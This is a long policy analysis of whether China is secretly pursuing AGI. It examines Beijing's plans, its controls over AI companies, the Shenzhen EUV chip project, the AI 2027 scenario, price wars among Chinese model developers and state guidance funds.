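The State Council publishes plans like AI Plus to tell thousands of local officials what to do, so the absence of AGI from AI Plus is good evidence that Beijing isn't asking them to pursue it. It is much weaker evidence about what a few laboratories might be doing in secret.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China has a secret AGI sprint, and that the public documents would be half as likely to look the way they do with a sprint as without one. Their estimate should fall to about 11 percent, which is a real drop, but not enough to reassure a policymaker who considers a Chinese victory catastrophic.

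Chan replies that Beijing does not act as if it has something to hide, since officials use the term openly and let company founders talk freely about AGI. This shows that general AI is not a forbidden subject, but it does not rule out a hidden program, because a government can fund both open and secret research in the same field.

Chan also looks at the government's actions, which are harder to fake than its statements. A government sprinting to build AGI would import as many advanced chips as possible, take over the data centers of companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, and stop developers from giving away their best models. Chan saw none of this in February 2026. China's planned national computing network is a long-term effort to use scattered data centers more efficiently, and the companies still control their own data centers.

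These signs would probably reveal a program that copied the American approach, because so many chips and so much electricity are hard to hide. They are less useful for detecting the kind of research Hannas describes, which might need far less of both. Hannas told The Washington Times (2025) that no one knows exactly how much China spends on research.

The public record fits a leadership that is undecided about AGI better than one that is secretly racing to build it or has no interest in it. Beijing funds several lines of research on general AI and is studying whether to build huge computing clusters, but it sets firm targets only for AI adoption. A government might act this way if it thought AGI was possible, doubted that it was close and wanted to keep the option open. If so, China is not yet racing to build AGI, though it could plausibly start.

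### Signs from the second half of 2026

The Five-Year Plan dates from March 2026, so it cannot show how China's leaders reacted to AI's progress later in the year. Local policy had changed little by the summer. On July 31, the Chongqing Municipal Government (2026) issued an AI plan that repeats the national target of more than 90 percent adoption by 2030 and aims for a core "intelligent economy" worth more than 250 billion yuan. It also calls for major breakthroughs in key technologies. However, a city plan written to match national guidance would be slow to reflect any change in the national leaders' thinking.

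In August, CNAS judged that AGI was becoming a higher priority for Beijing, which suggests a gradual change. At that summer's World AI Conference in Shanghai, Xi again emphasized open source and described AI as a public good, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026). Leaders of Chinese labs said they had felt no government pressure to stop releasing their models.

Asia Society also notes press reports that Beijing was considering export restrictions on advanced Chinese models. If adopted, these would be one of Chan's three warning signs, but they would not prove that Beijing wanted to be first to AGI. A government might also restrict a powerful model to keep a commercial advantage or to stop foreigners from using it for cyberattacks.

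## Whether Beijing directs and pools the work of its AI companies

A government that wants AGI still has to bring companies, chips and researchers together to build it. The American and Chinese atomic bomb programs had five features of this kind of mobilization: a single stated goal, a body with the authority to command, pooled resources, staff assigned to the work, and the suppression of rival projects. For frontier AI, the main resource to pool is computing power. A program can suppress rivals and still try several methods itself. The Manhattan Project did this, and because the US Army controlled the uranium, nobody outside the program could try another method.

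### The five marks in frontier AI

According to Transformer, the Chinese government has made no concerted move to centralize computing power, and would have to centralize it to make a serious state-led attempt to build AGI at scale. Transformer is referring to AGI as Silicon Valley defines it, so the point may not apply to the embodied research in Wuhan.

Officials have mostly helped companies get computing power separately. Local governments give start-ups vouchers that typically cover 20 to 50 percent of the cost, and MERICS found that Shenzhen, the most generous city, offers up to 500 million yuan in vouchers a year. According to *AI sector urged to better serve overall development* (Ren 2026), the head of the agency that oversees China's central state-owned enterprises told them in February 2026 to become key providers of AI computing infrastructure. If they comply, the state will own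 more of the country's chips, which could make a later takeover easier, but renting chips to many customers from one data center does not pool their research.

Chip production is more concentrated. According to MERICS, Huawei has access to as much as 70 percent of the capacity of SMIC, China's most advanced maker of processors. Huawei sells many of its AI chips to other companies, which use them for their own purposes.

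Chinese leaders have not given the companies a common goal either. The Jamestown Foundation calls AGI a top-priority project within an increasingly centralized planning system, but the Five-Year Plan's proposal to explore general AI gives laboratory directors no specific task or deadline. Caixin's commentary *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) called the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued" for a country whose developers had made seven of the 28 top-ranked language models. Matt Sheehan, a research fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, told Transformer that the Party has long asked what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals over the next five years.

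The evidence is less clear on whether a central body directs the companies' work. After ChatGPT's release, China's leaders gave the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, the job of coordinating AI policy across ministries. They did not announce this, and Sheehan finds it unclear in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* how the coordination works or how effective it is. After a 2023 reorganization, the science ministry became the office of a new Party body, the Central Science and Technology Commission.

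China therefore has institutions that could command an AI program. But getting ministries to agree is a much smaller job than directing laboratories, and there is no public evidence that either body tells DeepSeek or Alibaba what to research. The NDRC acquired its role quietly, though, so leaders may have made other arrangements that outsiders have not heard about.

As far as anyone outside the government can tell, it has not assigned researchers to a national project. Researchers still choose their employers, and companies still poach them from one another. Nor has the government stopped new companies from competing. *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* describes three large companies from other parts of the technology industry, which Osawa likens to Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash, that have begun building their own language models from scratch. A government that was short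 of advanced chips and wanted a single national effort would have good reason to stop a food delivery company from training its own model.

### Five ways to say no

Beijing still has a great deal of power over these companies, starting with approval of AI services. Since August 2023, companies have in effect needed approval from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before offering most chatbots to the Chinese public. A developer tests its model on a large bank of questions, including some the model should refuse to answer, and submits the results. Officials then run their own tests and can ask for changes. The rules exempt systems that a company does not offer to the public, so a laboratory could train a much more powerful model for internal use without applying.

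"Golden shares" are small stakes, usually about 1 percent, with unusual rights that give the state a say in a company. In 2021, state-backed investors took 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained one of its three board seats. A director can learn of plans early and object to them. But the government has mostly taken golden shares in companies with news and video platforms, which suggests its main concern is what people see online.

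In May 2026, government agencies began requiring some leading AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before going abroad, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026). Gulf News' *China imposes travel limits on AI workers at private firms* reports that the agencies choose people for their strategic value, regardless of seniority or employer. A government that later wanted to draft researchers could use a list of these people. For now, the requirement restricts their travel without changing what they work on.

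Officials can also steer companies toward Chinese chips by limiting imports, as they did with Nvidia's H200, but this can slow research. MERICS reported in 2025 that DeepSeek had judged Huawei's best AI chip at the time inadequate for training, and that Huawei's chips crashed often and at random. Chinese companies have had more time to adapt since then.

The government's most visible power is its control over money and ownership. Chinese companies must register overseas share listings with the securities regulator, which can block a listing on national security grounds. According to Quartz (2026), Chinese agencies have also told Moonshot AI and StepFun, another model developer, to reject American investment unless they get clearance first. ByteDance faces similar limits.

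The best example of Beijing's control over foreign deals is Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents. Manus had moved its legal home to Singapore, and Meta agreed to buy it for about $2 billion. The Commerce Ministry opened an investigation in January 2026, and since March the authorities have barred two co-founders from leaving China, according to The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus*. On April 27 the NDRC prohibited the deal and told the parties to undo it. Zhou (*The Meta-Manus deal*, 2026) thinks this was probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign takeover in Chinese AI under investment rules that took effect in 2021. The law firm O'Melveny notes that the NDRC's decision was a single sentence with no explanation, and concludes that moving a company abroad will not put it beyond Beijing's reach if its technology or founders came from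 China.

The Manus case is strong evidence that Beijing can block an AI company's plans, and some evidence that it was not directing Manus beforehand. A start-up working under state orders would be very unlikely to move to Singapore and sell itself to Meta, and officials stepped in after the companies had announced the deal.

An official can block a stock listing or a flight without understanding a company's research. To organize that research, officials would have to choose a technical direction, divide scarce chips among teams, make rivals share their best ideas and recognize when an approach was failing. None of the powers Beijing has used so far does these things. *China's Approach to AI* (Yu 2026) uses the phrase "managed pluralism," which suits a system where many companies compete within limits that officials set.

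Still, enough prohibitions can amount to a kind of direction. A founder who needs permission to travel, raise American money or sell the company has few alternatives to domestic backers, and would find it hard to refuse an invitation to join a national project. In February 2026, central state-owned enterprises formed a consortium on AI for robots with private companies, universities and research institutes, according to Xinhua's *China's central SOEs launch embodied intelligence consortium* (2026). The consortium shows that Beijing can bring private companies into joint research, but not that they share their most valuable results with one another. Cooperation is also easier on robots than on the chatbots on which these companies' fortunes depend.

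### China's Manhattan Project for chips

At least one Chinese technology program does look mobilized. Making the most advanced chips requires lithography machines that print circuits on silicon with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only ASML of the Netherlands sells these machines, and it has never sold one to a customer in China. According to Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025), a team in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen finished a working prototype of an EUV machine in early 2025. Reuters relied mainly on two anonymous people with knowledge of the project, who compared it to the Manhattan Project. The Chinese authorities did not comment.

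| Mark | Frontier AI models | EUV lithography |
|---|---|---|
| Single stated goal | "Exploring" general AI, with no deadline | Working chips from the prototype by 2028 |
| Command body | The NDRC coordinates ministries | A Party leader runs chip strategy; Huawei coordinates the work |
| Pooled resources | Companies keep their own data centers | Companies and state institutes contribute parts, research and thousands of engineers |
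| Assigned staff | Researchers choose their employers | Recruits work under false names; some Huawei staff sleep on site |
| Suppression of rivals | New companies keep entering | Unclear; a Shanghai start-up has shown its own light source |

Ding Xuexiang, a Party leader and confidant of Xi, heads the Central Science and Technology Commission, whose office is the science ministry. The commission's involvement in chips makes it a plausible candidate to run an AI program if Xi wanted one.

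Most of the Shenzhen project's methods depend on copying. Its core staff are Chinese-born former ASML engineers, many of them recently retired, and Reuters' sources thought the team could hardly have succeeded without them. In 2019 China began a drive to recruit chip experts working abroad, offering signing bonuses of at least 3 million yuan (about $420,000). The project buys old ASML parts secondhand, sometimes through intermediaries that hide the real buyer. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble lithography components while a camera films each desk, and they earn bonuses when they succeed.

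The machine fills most of a factory floor and can generate EUV light, but it had made no working chips when Reuters described it, and still had made none by August 2026, according to James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. Chinese companies were making only about five of the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines a year, compared with ASML's 130. A senior Huawei executive told foreign journalists in September that China was developing EUV equipment but still relied on DUV, according to IT之家's *余承东：EUV光刻机是制造先进芯片的关键，国内目前正在研发* (2026). That month, Li (2026), in *Huawei orchestrates China's DUV lithography push to cut reliance on ASML*, described Huawei backing important suppliers and connecting them with SMIC and other chipmakers.

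In October, Langdao Silex, a Shanghai start-up, unveiled an EUV light source and claimed that 90 percent of its components were Chinese. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li 2026) puts its output at 15 watts. ASML had reached about 250 watts before chipmakers used its machines for mass production. Langdao promises a commercial product within three to five years, but the experts cited in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo 2026) doubt that China can build a viable EUV machine within a decade. One of them told Jo that state-backed projects are under pressure to show results and that publicizing a prototype can attract money.

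Reuters' sources considered 2030 a more realistic date for working chips than the official target of 2028. ASML took 18 years to go from its first prototype in 2001 to commercially available chips in 2019. Mobilization may well have sped China up, but after six years it had produced only a prototype and had not yet made any chips.

The Shenzhen project is the best evidence for the premise that Beijing coordinates the work of its AI companies. Huawei is at the center of the project, which refutes the general claim that Beijing can no longer organize a large, secret technical effort around private companies. The prototype also existed for most of a year before the press found out, so a lack of press reports is weaker evidence that no such effort exists.

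### Copying a machine and inventing a model

Lithography suits this approach because the engineers know that the machine can be built and roughly how. ASML's machines fire lasers at drops of molten tin 50,000 times a second, turning the tin into a plasma that gives off EUV light. Extremely precise mirrors then focus the light. The Chinese team has struggled most with the optics because it cannot get systems like those the German company Zeiss makes for ASML. When the problem is this specific, a manager can offer "uncapped" salaries to optics researchers, as an institute in Changchun did, and measure whether the researchers are succeeding.

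A known design also lets managers divide the work. Huawei keeps its chip teams apart, and few know what the others are doing. This separation is tolerable when everyone is copying parts of a machine that already fits together, but it would be damaging in a field where researchers don't yet know which parts they need and often get ideas from other groups.

Nobody can give an AGI project such a precise list of problems. Researchers disagree about whether larger language models, embodied systems or something new will lead to AGI, and a government that forced every laboratory onto one approach could pick the wrong one. China's competing companies are in effect trying many approaches at once. They duplicate a lot of work, but one company's mistake does not stop the others.

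The contrast has limits. The Manhattan Project succeeded without a foreign bomb to copy, and if China's aim were only to match American models, its position would be more like the Shenzhen team's. Once an American company has shown that a method works, training a large model is mostly an engineering problem. Progress is easy to measure, and the bottleneck, advanced chips, is well known. Mobilization is therefore a more plausible way for China to catch up than to reach AGI first. This point helps advocates who fear that China will steal or copy an American breakthrough, but not those who say China is about to pull ahead.

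### The merger in "AI 2027"

According to the latent mobilization argument, China could quickly acquire all five marks once its leaders decided to. *AI 2027*, a scenario that former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published with four co-authors in April 2025, gives the most detailed account of how this might happen. Manuel, who shared it on the Effective Altruism Forum, called it the most well-researched scenario of its kind.

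In the AI 2027 scenario, China's leader decides in mid-2026 to commit fully to AI. Companies must start sharing information immediately, and over the next year the best researchers merge into a collective under DeepCent, a fictional company. At first the companies share only ideas, but by the end of 2026 they are sharing trained models and dividing tasks among their data centers. The government creates a secure zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, with a giant data center, offices and housing. Almost half of China's AI computing power works for the collective, and more than 80 percent of new chips go to the zone.

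By early December 2026, no merger of this kind had come to light. The secrecy of the lithography project shows that this doesn't prove there was none, but a merger would be much harder to hide than one laboratory in Shenzhen because it would involve famous researchers at companies with hundreds of millions of users. Beijing became more protective of its AI industry in 2026, as the travel limits and the Manus decision show, but it protected the companies separately.

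The scenario may simply be running late. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, found that AI had progressed at 58 to 66 percent of the predicted rate. At that rate, the events the scenario set in mid-2026, about 15 months after publication, would arrive after 23 to 26 months, in the spring of 2027. This assumes that Chinese leaders respond to AI's progress rather than to the date, and that progress did not speed up after 2025.

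A missed date is also weak evidence of how fast China could act after a decision, because its leaders have not made one. The work they would face can be estimated.

Sharing ideas would be the quickest step. Officials could order the companies' research chiefs to meet within weeks, although those who expected to compete again would have reason to withhold some ideas. Moving the researchers would take longer. The authorities already know which researchers matter most and can keep them in the country, and the Shenzhen project found engineers willing to work in isolation under false names. But the project attracted many of them with large bonuses, and some AI researchers would give up valuable shares in their companies.

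Ownership would also complicate a formal merger, because several of the companies have stock-market investors. Those investors would have to be bought out or made to bear the loss, and either would make it harder for Chinese technology companies to raise money afterward. The government could avoid this by leaving the companies intact and requisitioning their staff and chips.

Computing power would probably take the longest to assemble. In the scenario, China has the equivalent of 3 million Nvidia H100 chips by mid-2026, twice as many as a year earlier. The zone holds 2 million by early 2027 and 5 million later. Even 2 million by early 2027 looks optimistic. If China kept adding 1.5 million chips a year and sent 80 percent of them to the zone, reaching 2 million would take 20 months. If the national total kept doubling every year and the zone received the same share of new chips, it would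 take 10 to 11 months. A site with 2 million chips would need roughly one to two years from the decision, and longer if chips were scarcer.

Leaving the chips where they are would be faster. Kokotajlo and colleagues assume that the collective uses existing data centers before the new one is ready. Those data centers contain several generations of Nvidia chips and chips from Huawei and other Chinese designers, and a model that runs on one kind may need substantial changes to run on another. According to MERICS, Alibaba has developed a way to train a single model on a mix of foreign and Chinese chips, which would help. Getting companies with different hardware and software to work together reliably would probably still take months.

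Many of those chips are also in use, running search engines, video recommendations and chatbots, which is one reason Kokotajlo and colleagues leave about half of China's computing power outside the collective. Taking much more would work against AI Plus, since local officials could hardly meet its adoption targets if the government removed the chips that run AI services. Customers would notice the shortage, and companies with American shareholders, such as Alibaba and Baidu, would have to explain it. Washington would therefore probably have some warning of a full merger, perhaps several months before the new site was finished.

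A smaller operation might give no such warning. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* considers what could happen if a Chinese company matched Mythos, the model Anthropic restricted access to in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. In one hypothetical path, the Chinese model stays inside laboratories and government ministries, and outsiders hear only rumors about it. If one company succeeded, officials could bring this about without merging any companies. They would only need to keep that company from releasing the model, and Beijing has already shown that it can stop a company.

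## Price wars and duplicated effort among Chinese model developers

Most of China's leading AI developers build similar language models and sell them to the same customers. Since 2024 they have competed for those customers with price cuts and giveaways, and some have had losses several times their revenue. Critics of the race argument take this waste as evidence that Beijing isn't directing the developers. Two US House committees, however, argue that the Chinese state is helping its companies undercut American ones.

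### How developers charge for a model

Businesses usually use a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send text to the developer's servers and get answers back. The developer charges by the token, a fragment of text. According to Fortune (2024), 1,000 tokens are about 750 English words. Developers usually charge more for output, the text the model writes, than for input, the text a customer sends.

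Each customer request uses chips and electricity, while research and training cost the same however many customers sign up. A developer can therefore charge more than it costs to run its model and still lose a lot of money, because it spends so much on building the next one. People who accuse Chinese companies of selling below cost often don't say whether that cost includes research and training.

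When several models do a job about equally well, customers can easily switch to the cheapest. If one internet company cuts prices, "the others have to follow or risk falling behind," a research head at Sina Weibo said in Chen and Zheng's *Baidu Follows Alibaba’s Steep LLM Price Cut* (2024). No company was large enough to set prices for the rest. The market leader had only 9.4 percent of the market in 2024, and the top five together had about a third, according to Zhipu's prospectus, which ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO* examines.

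Cloud companies also cut model prices to sell their other services. KrASIA's *LLM prices hit rock bottom in China* describes their models as a "storefront" for these services, so a customer who comes for a cheap model may stay to buy storage and computing power. Alibaba can afford this without help from the state. Its AI-related products brought in almost 9 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2026, according to Xinhua's *오픈AI발 가격 경쟁에 중국 LLM도 가세...상용화 역량이 성패 가른다* (2026).

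### The price war of May 2024

On May 6, 2024, DeepSeek released its V2 model at 1 yuan per million input tokens and 2 yuan per million output tokens. Baidu was charging 120 yuan per million output tokens for its flagship model. DeepSeek was little known outside the industry, but much larger companies responded with price cuts within about two weeks.

| Date in May 2024 | Model | Earlier price (yuan per million tokens) | New price |
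|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | DeepSeek-V2 | New model | 1 for input, 2 for output |
| 11 to 13 | Zhipu's GLM-3-Turbo | 5 | 1 |
| 15 | ByteDance's Doubao Pro | New model | 0.8 |
| 21 | Alibaba's Qwen-Long | 20 for input | 0.5 for input |
| 21 | Baidu's Ernie Speed and Ernie Lite | Paid | Free |

Baidu made its two models free about four hours after Alibaba's announcement. Tencent and iFlytek, a partly state-owned speech technology company, soon offered free models too, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent, iFlytek Join China's LLM Price War*.

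The companies' announcements made the cuts look larger than they were. *ByteDance's Volcano Engine Starts Price War in China's Enterprise LLMs Sector* (Lv, 2024) reports ByteDance's claim that Doubao Pro cost 99.3 percent less than the industry average. That implies an average of about 114 yuan per million tokens, close to the price of Baidu's flagship and far above the 5 yuan Zhipu had been charging for GLM-3-Turbo. Alibaba's 97 percent cut applied to input tokens. Baidu, Tencent and iFlytek gave away only their lighter models, and iFlytek still charged 21 yuan for its best one.

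One start-up, 01.AI, refused to join the price war. Its chief executive, Kai-Fu Lee, said it would keep charging 20 yuan for its newest model. Less than a year later, it gave up training the largest models, although the price war was only one of the pressures on it.

Suppose a customer sent Qwen-Long a billion tokens a month, or roughly 750 million English words. Alibaba would have earned 20,000 yuan a month for processing that input at the old price of 20 yuan per million tokens, but 500 yuan at the new price of 0.5 yuan. The customer would have to send 40 times as much text for Alibaba to earn the same amount as before.

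Extra usage helps Alibaba only if the new price covers the cost of running the model. If that cost were 1 yuan per million tokens (an invented figure), Alibaba would make 19,000 yuan a month on this customer before the cut and lose 500 yuan a month after it. If the customer then sent 40 times as much text, the monthly loss would grow to 20,000 yuan. A cut this deep makes sense if running costs are falling quickly, or if the customer also buys something more profitable.

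ByteDance said in December 2024 that its Doubao models were processing 4 trillion tokens a day, 33 times as many as in May, according to The Star's *TikTok parent ByteDance intensifies China AI rivalry with 85% price cut* (2024). If Qwen-Long's volume had grown at the same rate, its revenue from input tokens would still have been about 18 percent lower than before its price cut. TechNode (2026) reported that daily use across China rose from about 100 billion tokens in early 2024 to 140 trillion in March 2026.

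### Giveaways and losses

The companies also pay people to use their chatbots. Before the Lunar New Year in February 2026, Alibaba promised to spend 3 billion yuan on attracting users, Tencent 1 billion and Baidu 500 million, according to Reuters' *Alibaba to spend $431 million for Lunar New Year AI push* (2026). Alibaba gave each user of its Qwen app a 25-yuan voucher. ByteDance held a sweepstakes with 100,000 prizes, including electric cars and humanoid robots, The Information reported.

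More than 130 million people used Qwen's shopping features over the Lunar New Year holiday, according to Caixin Global's *China’s Tech Giants Wage Lunar New Year Subsidy War* (2026). If Alibaba spent everything it promised on the subsidy campaign, it paid about 23 yuan per user. The campaign seems to have brought Qwen close to the market leader, ByteDance's Doubao, at least briefly. On February 7, Qwen had 73.5 million daily users and Doubao had 78.7 million.

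These sums are large compared with what companies earn from selling access to models. The whole Chinese market for models sold through the cloud was worth only 1.29 billion yuan in the first half of 2025, according to Caixin Global (2025). Zhipu alone lost 2.36 billion yuan in the same six months.

Zhipu and MiniMax had to publish their accounts when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Caixin Global (2026) reported that in 2024 Zhipu lost 2.96 billion yuan on revenue of 312 million yuan, and MiniMax lost $465 million on revenue of $30.5 million.

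MiniMax's reported losses make its position look worse than it was. It announced a loss of 12.76 billion yuan for 2025, but the loss was 1.92 billion excluding changes in the value of its financial liabilities, according to China Daily's *MiniMax prepares for A-share launch* (2026). These liabilities included shares that early investors could convert or redeem. As the shares rose in value, accounting rules counted the increase as a loss, although MiniMax spent no cash.

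The companies' next accounts show where the money went.

| First half of 2026 | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 954 million yuan | $117 million |
| Left after the cost of providing the service | 252 million yuan | $21 million |
| Research and development | 2.13 billion yuan | $297 million |
| Net loss | 2.07 billion yuan | $358 million |

Both companies earned more from customers than it cost to serve them. Zhipu's entire loss came from research, without which it would have made about 59 million yuan. Zhipu's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports that the margin on its API business rose by about 25 percentage points over the year to 24.6 percent, so in the first half of 2025 the company was selling tokens for roughly what they cost to produce.

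### Prices in 2026

In early 2026 Chinese companies started raising prices. CnTechPost's *Surging AI demand forces Tencent Cloud to increase computing service fees* (2026) reports that Zhipu raised its API prices by up to 100 percent in February, after demand for a new model left it short of computing power, and raised them again in April. Alibaba announced increases of 5 to 34 percent on AI computing products. Tencent raised the prices of some models on its platform for building AI agents by more than 400 percent, according to Jiemian's *Alibaba, Baidu raise AI service prices as computing demand climbs*.

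By May some companies were cutting prices again. Xiaomi, which makes phones and cars as well as models, reduced some API prices by up to 99 percent. DeepSeek cut the price of its V4-Pro model by 75 percent. In August DeepSeek began charging half price outside busy hours, and in September it lowered prices again.

Average prices still rose. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, found in October that a standardized average price for Chinese models had risen from 6.8 yuan in the second half of 2025 to 13.46 yuan in 2026. Comparable foreign models released in 2026 cost about 118 yuan, almost nine times as much.

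The average price could rise while famous models became cheaper because developers were also selling more capable models at higher prices. Zhipu's average API price roughly doubled between January and August, and the company then released a small model at a tenth of the price of an earlier flagship. Moonshot AI priced its very large Kimi K3 model on performance, according to *The Price of Intelligence* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026), which is adapted from reporting by the Chinese outlet LatePost. Developers were starting to aim at different customers, which makes their work less duplicative than it was in 2024.

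The competition affected American companies too. Liu (2026) reported in *China’s AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* that OpenAI was cutting the price of one model by 80 percent and that Anthropic had dropped a planned price increase.

### Idle data centers and the campaign against involution

Local governments have also duplicated effort. After ChatGPT appeared, Chinese cities and provinces announced hundreds of AI data centers, often before they had customers. By early 2025, Chinese media estimated that as much as 80 percent of the new computing capacity was unused. Beijing responded by starting to plan a national network to sell the surplus.

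Idle data centers and a shortage of computing power can exist at the same time. Some of the new sites had chips unsuitable for large models, and others were too far from big cities to answer users quickly. Chinese models were processing about 500 trillion tokens a day in June 2026, nearly four times as many as in December 2025, so some of the idle capacity may now be in use.

A data center is easy to show to a superior, as were the camera systems that mayors bought after the 2017 AI plan. In July 2025 Xi asked whether every province really needed to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. He probably would not have needed to ask if the provinces had been carrying out a central plan that gave each of them a different job.

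Xi's question was part of a campaign against involution (*neijuan*), the Chinese term for competition so intense that companies spend more and more for little gain. The Politburo warned against it in July 2024. The campaign has focused on solar panels, electric cars, batteries and food delivery, but in August 2025 an NDRC official promised to prevent "disorderly competition" in AI too. On February 14, 2026, during the Lunar New Year giveaways, the market regulator summoned seven internet companies and warned them against "excessive competition." The seven included JD.com and Meituan, which were also competing over food delivery, so AI was probably not the regulator's only concern.

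The warning had little visible effect on model prices, since Xiaomi made its 99 percent cut three months later. Either the regulator was not very worried about API prices or it could not easily stop companies from cutting them, and neither fits a government that sets the prices itself.

### Three explanations for the losses

Graylin and other critics of the race argument think Chinese developers are simply fighting to survive. The price war of May 2024 supports this view, because an offshoot of a hedge fund started it and large tech companies responded to one another's price cuts within hours. Nobody has produced an instruction from Beijing to any of them. This is good evidence that officials were not dividing up research or setting prices, but weaker evidence that the state has no strategy, because a government can deliberately support many competing companies and let the market choose among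 them.

After a joint investigation in 2026, the House Committee on Homeland Security and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party concluded that state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidized computing power help leading Chinese developers sustain heavy losses while charging prices that American companies struggle to match. The committees compare the developers to Huawei, whose cheap telecoms equipment spread through American networks until Congress funded a $5 billion program to remove it.

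The accounts of Zhipu and MiniMax for 2026 don't show prices below the cost of running the models, which is where one would expect them to be if the state were paying companies to undercut foreigners. DeepSeek seems to be very profitable on each token. Its founder told investors in May that he wanted API revenue to cover the cost of equipment within ten months. At that rate, equipment that lasts five years would earn six times its cost, a margin of about 83 percent before other expenses. The Information reported an actual margin of 82.9 percent for the first seven months of 2026.

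A source in Global Times' *Global AI token prices plunge as technology improves* (2026) disagreed, saying DeepSeek's prices were approaching the cost of the electricity alone. Both claims rest on anonymous sources, but the reported margin is more credible because it closely matches the target DeepSeek's founder had described. Cheap tokens can result from efficient engineering. Brookings describes techniques that can halve the memory a model needs without worsening its performance, and Zhipu says it cut its own running costs per token by 80 percent in 2026.

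A company with a healthy margin may still be subsidized, though, because subsidized computing power lowers the costs it reports. Zhipu spent 1.15 billion yuan on computing services for research in the first half of 2025, according to Caixin Global (2026), so cheaper computing would help it a great deal. But even all of Shenzhen's computing vouchers, worth at most 500 million yuan a year, would cover only about a fifth of what Zhipu lost in those six months. Shanghai's vouchers also pay part of the API fees of companies that use AI models, according to the city's economy and information technology commission (*上海市经济信息化委关于组织2026年度上海市“模塑申城”工程相关补贴申报工作的通知*, 2026). This raises demand for models, but the customer chooses which developer gets the money.

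Zhipu fits the description of a state-supported company better than MiniMax does. Zhipu's backers include local-government funds, and in the first nine months of 2025, public-sector and telecoms customers provided 43 percent of its revenue from installing models on customers' own computers. This installation work brought in most of Zhipu's revenue in 2025 but only 13.5 percent in the first half of 2026. MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) shows that almost 61 percent of the company's revenue came from outside mainland China. ChinaTalk found that MiniMax had sought government money less actively than Zhipu, and the largest dollar investor in MiniMax's stock-market listing was Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund.

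The House committees also warn that Chinese companies will raise prices once foreigners depend on them. Prices did rise in early 2026, but mainly because computing power was scarce, and rivals soon cut theirs again. A company can't easily exploit its customers while competitors offer something similar for less. The warning would be more convincing if most of the developers failed and the survivors then raised prices together.

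Electric cars and solar panels suggest a third explanation. Local governments supported far more companies in both industries than the market needed. Prices collapsed, and many companies failed. The survivors learned to manufacture so cheaply that China now makes more than 80 percent of the world's solar panels and about 70 percent of its electric cars. Anyone judging by the bankruptcies alone would have badly underestimated both industries.

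If AI is following the same path, costs should fall quickly, weaker companies should leave and the survivors should sell abroad. The fall in costs and MiniMax's foreign revenue fit this pattern. The evidence on companies leaving is mixed. 01.AI has stopped trying to build the largest models, and ByteDance had 37.5 percent of the cloud market for models by the first half of 2025, but new companies are still entering.

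This third explanation is compatible with parts of the other two, because companies can compete without central direction while local subsidies keep too many of them in business. It fits the evidence on cheap models best, but it also depends on foreign customers. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) warns that China could be left with "stranded excess capacity" if the United States and its allies closed their markets to Chinese connected technology.

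### Whether fragmentation means weakness

Chinese developers have won many users while competing with one another. Fortune (2026) reported that in mid-July 2026 the five most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers choose among models, were all Chinese. The American coding company Cursor built one of its models on Moonshot's Kimi. OpenRouter's rankings overstate the popularity of Chinese models because its users can easily switch to whatever is cheapest, but they would not use models that couldn't do the work.

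Low prices can hurt investors without hurting the country. Semafor reported that a price war was threatening Chinese technology companies' margins and that their shares had fallen. Solar investors lost a lot of money while China took over the industry.

The solar comparison is least helpful on AGI. A second factory making the same panel doubles output, but a second company training nearly the same model adds little. If ten companies split China's limited supply of advanced chips equally, each could attempt a training run at most a tenth as large as a merged project could. This fragmentation would be a serious weakness if AGI depended on the largest possible run.

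Duplicated effort would be much less of a handicap if progress depended on new ideas and efficient engineering. Chinese developers often publish their techniques, so a good idea at one company soon helps the rest, and price competition pushes them to get more out of each chip. If Beijing merged the developers to end the duplication, it could train a larger model, but it might remove the competition that made Chinese models cheap.

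## Chinese state money and computing power compared with US private spending

The resources premise is that China's effort is big enough to reach AGI. Most of the Chinese figures that make headlines are the announced sizes of state funds, which are hard to compare with what American companies spend. A fund's announced size may include money not yet contributed, and the fund may take 15 or 20 years to invest the full amount, while a company's capital expenditure (capex), its spending on data centers, chips and other long-lived assets, covers a single quarter or year.

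### How a guidance fund raises and spends money

A government guidance fund is a state-sponsored investment fund. A ministry or city commits the first part of the money, then invites banks, insurers and companies to add to it. The fund buys stakes in companies directly or puts money into smaller sub-funds, which raise more outside money and choose companies themselves. Investors usually pay in their commitments over several years, as the managers find companies to back.

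Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai boosts key industries with new fund investments* (2026) describes a typical case, in which three city funds chose 17 sub-funds in January 2026 and planned to put 4.71 billion yuan into them. The sub-funds' combined size was 22.89 billion yuan, so the city funds were supplying about a fifth of that total. Some of the rest could come from state-owned investors, and neither figure measures how much the sub-funds have invested in companies. Only six of the 17 specialize in AI.

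China Daily's *Shanghai fund to start selecting sub-funds soon* (2025) describes a 10-billion-yuan fund that the government pays for entirely. Over its 15-year life, it would invest an average of about 670 million yuan a year across several industries.

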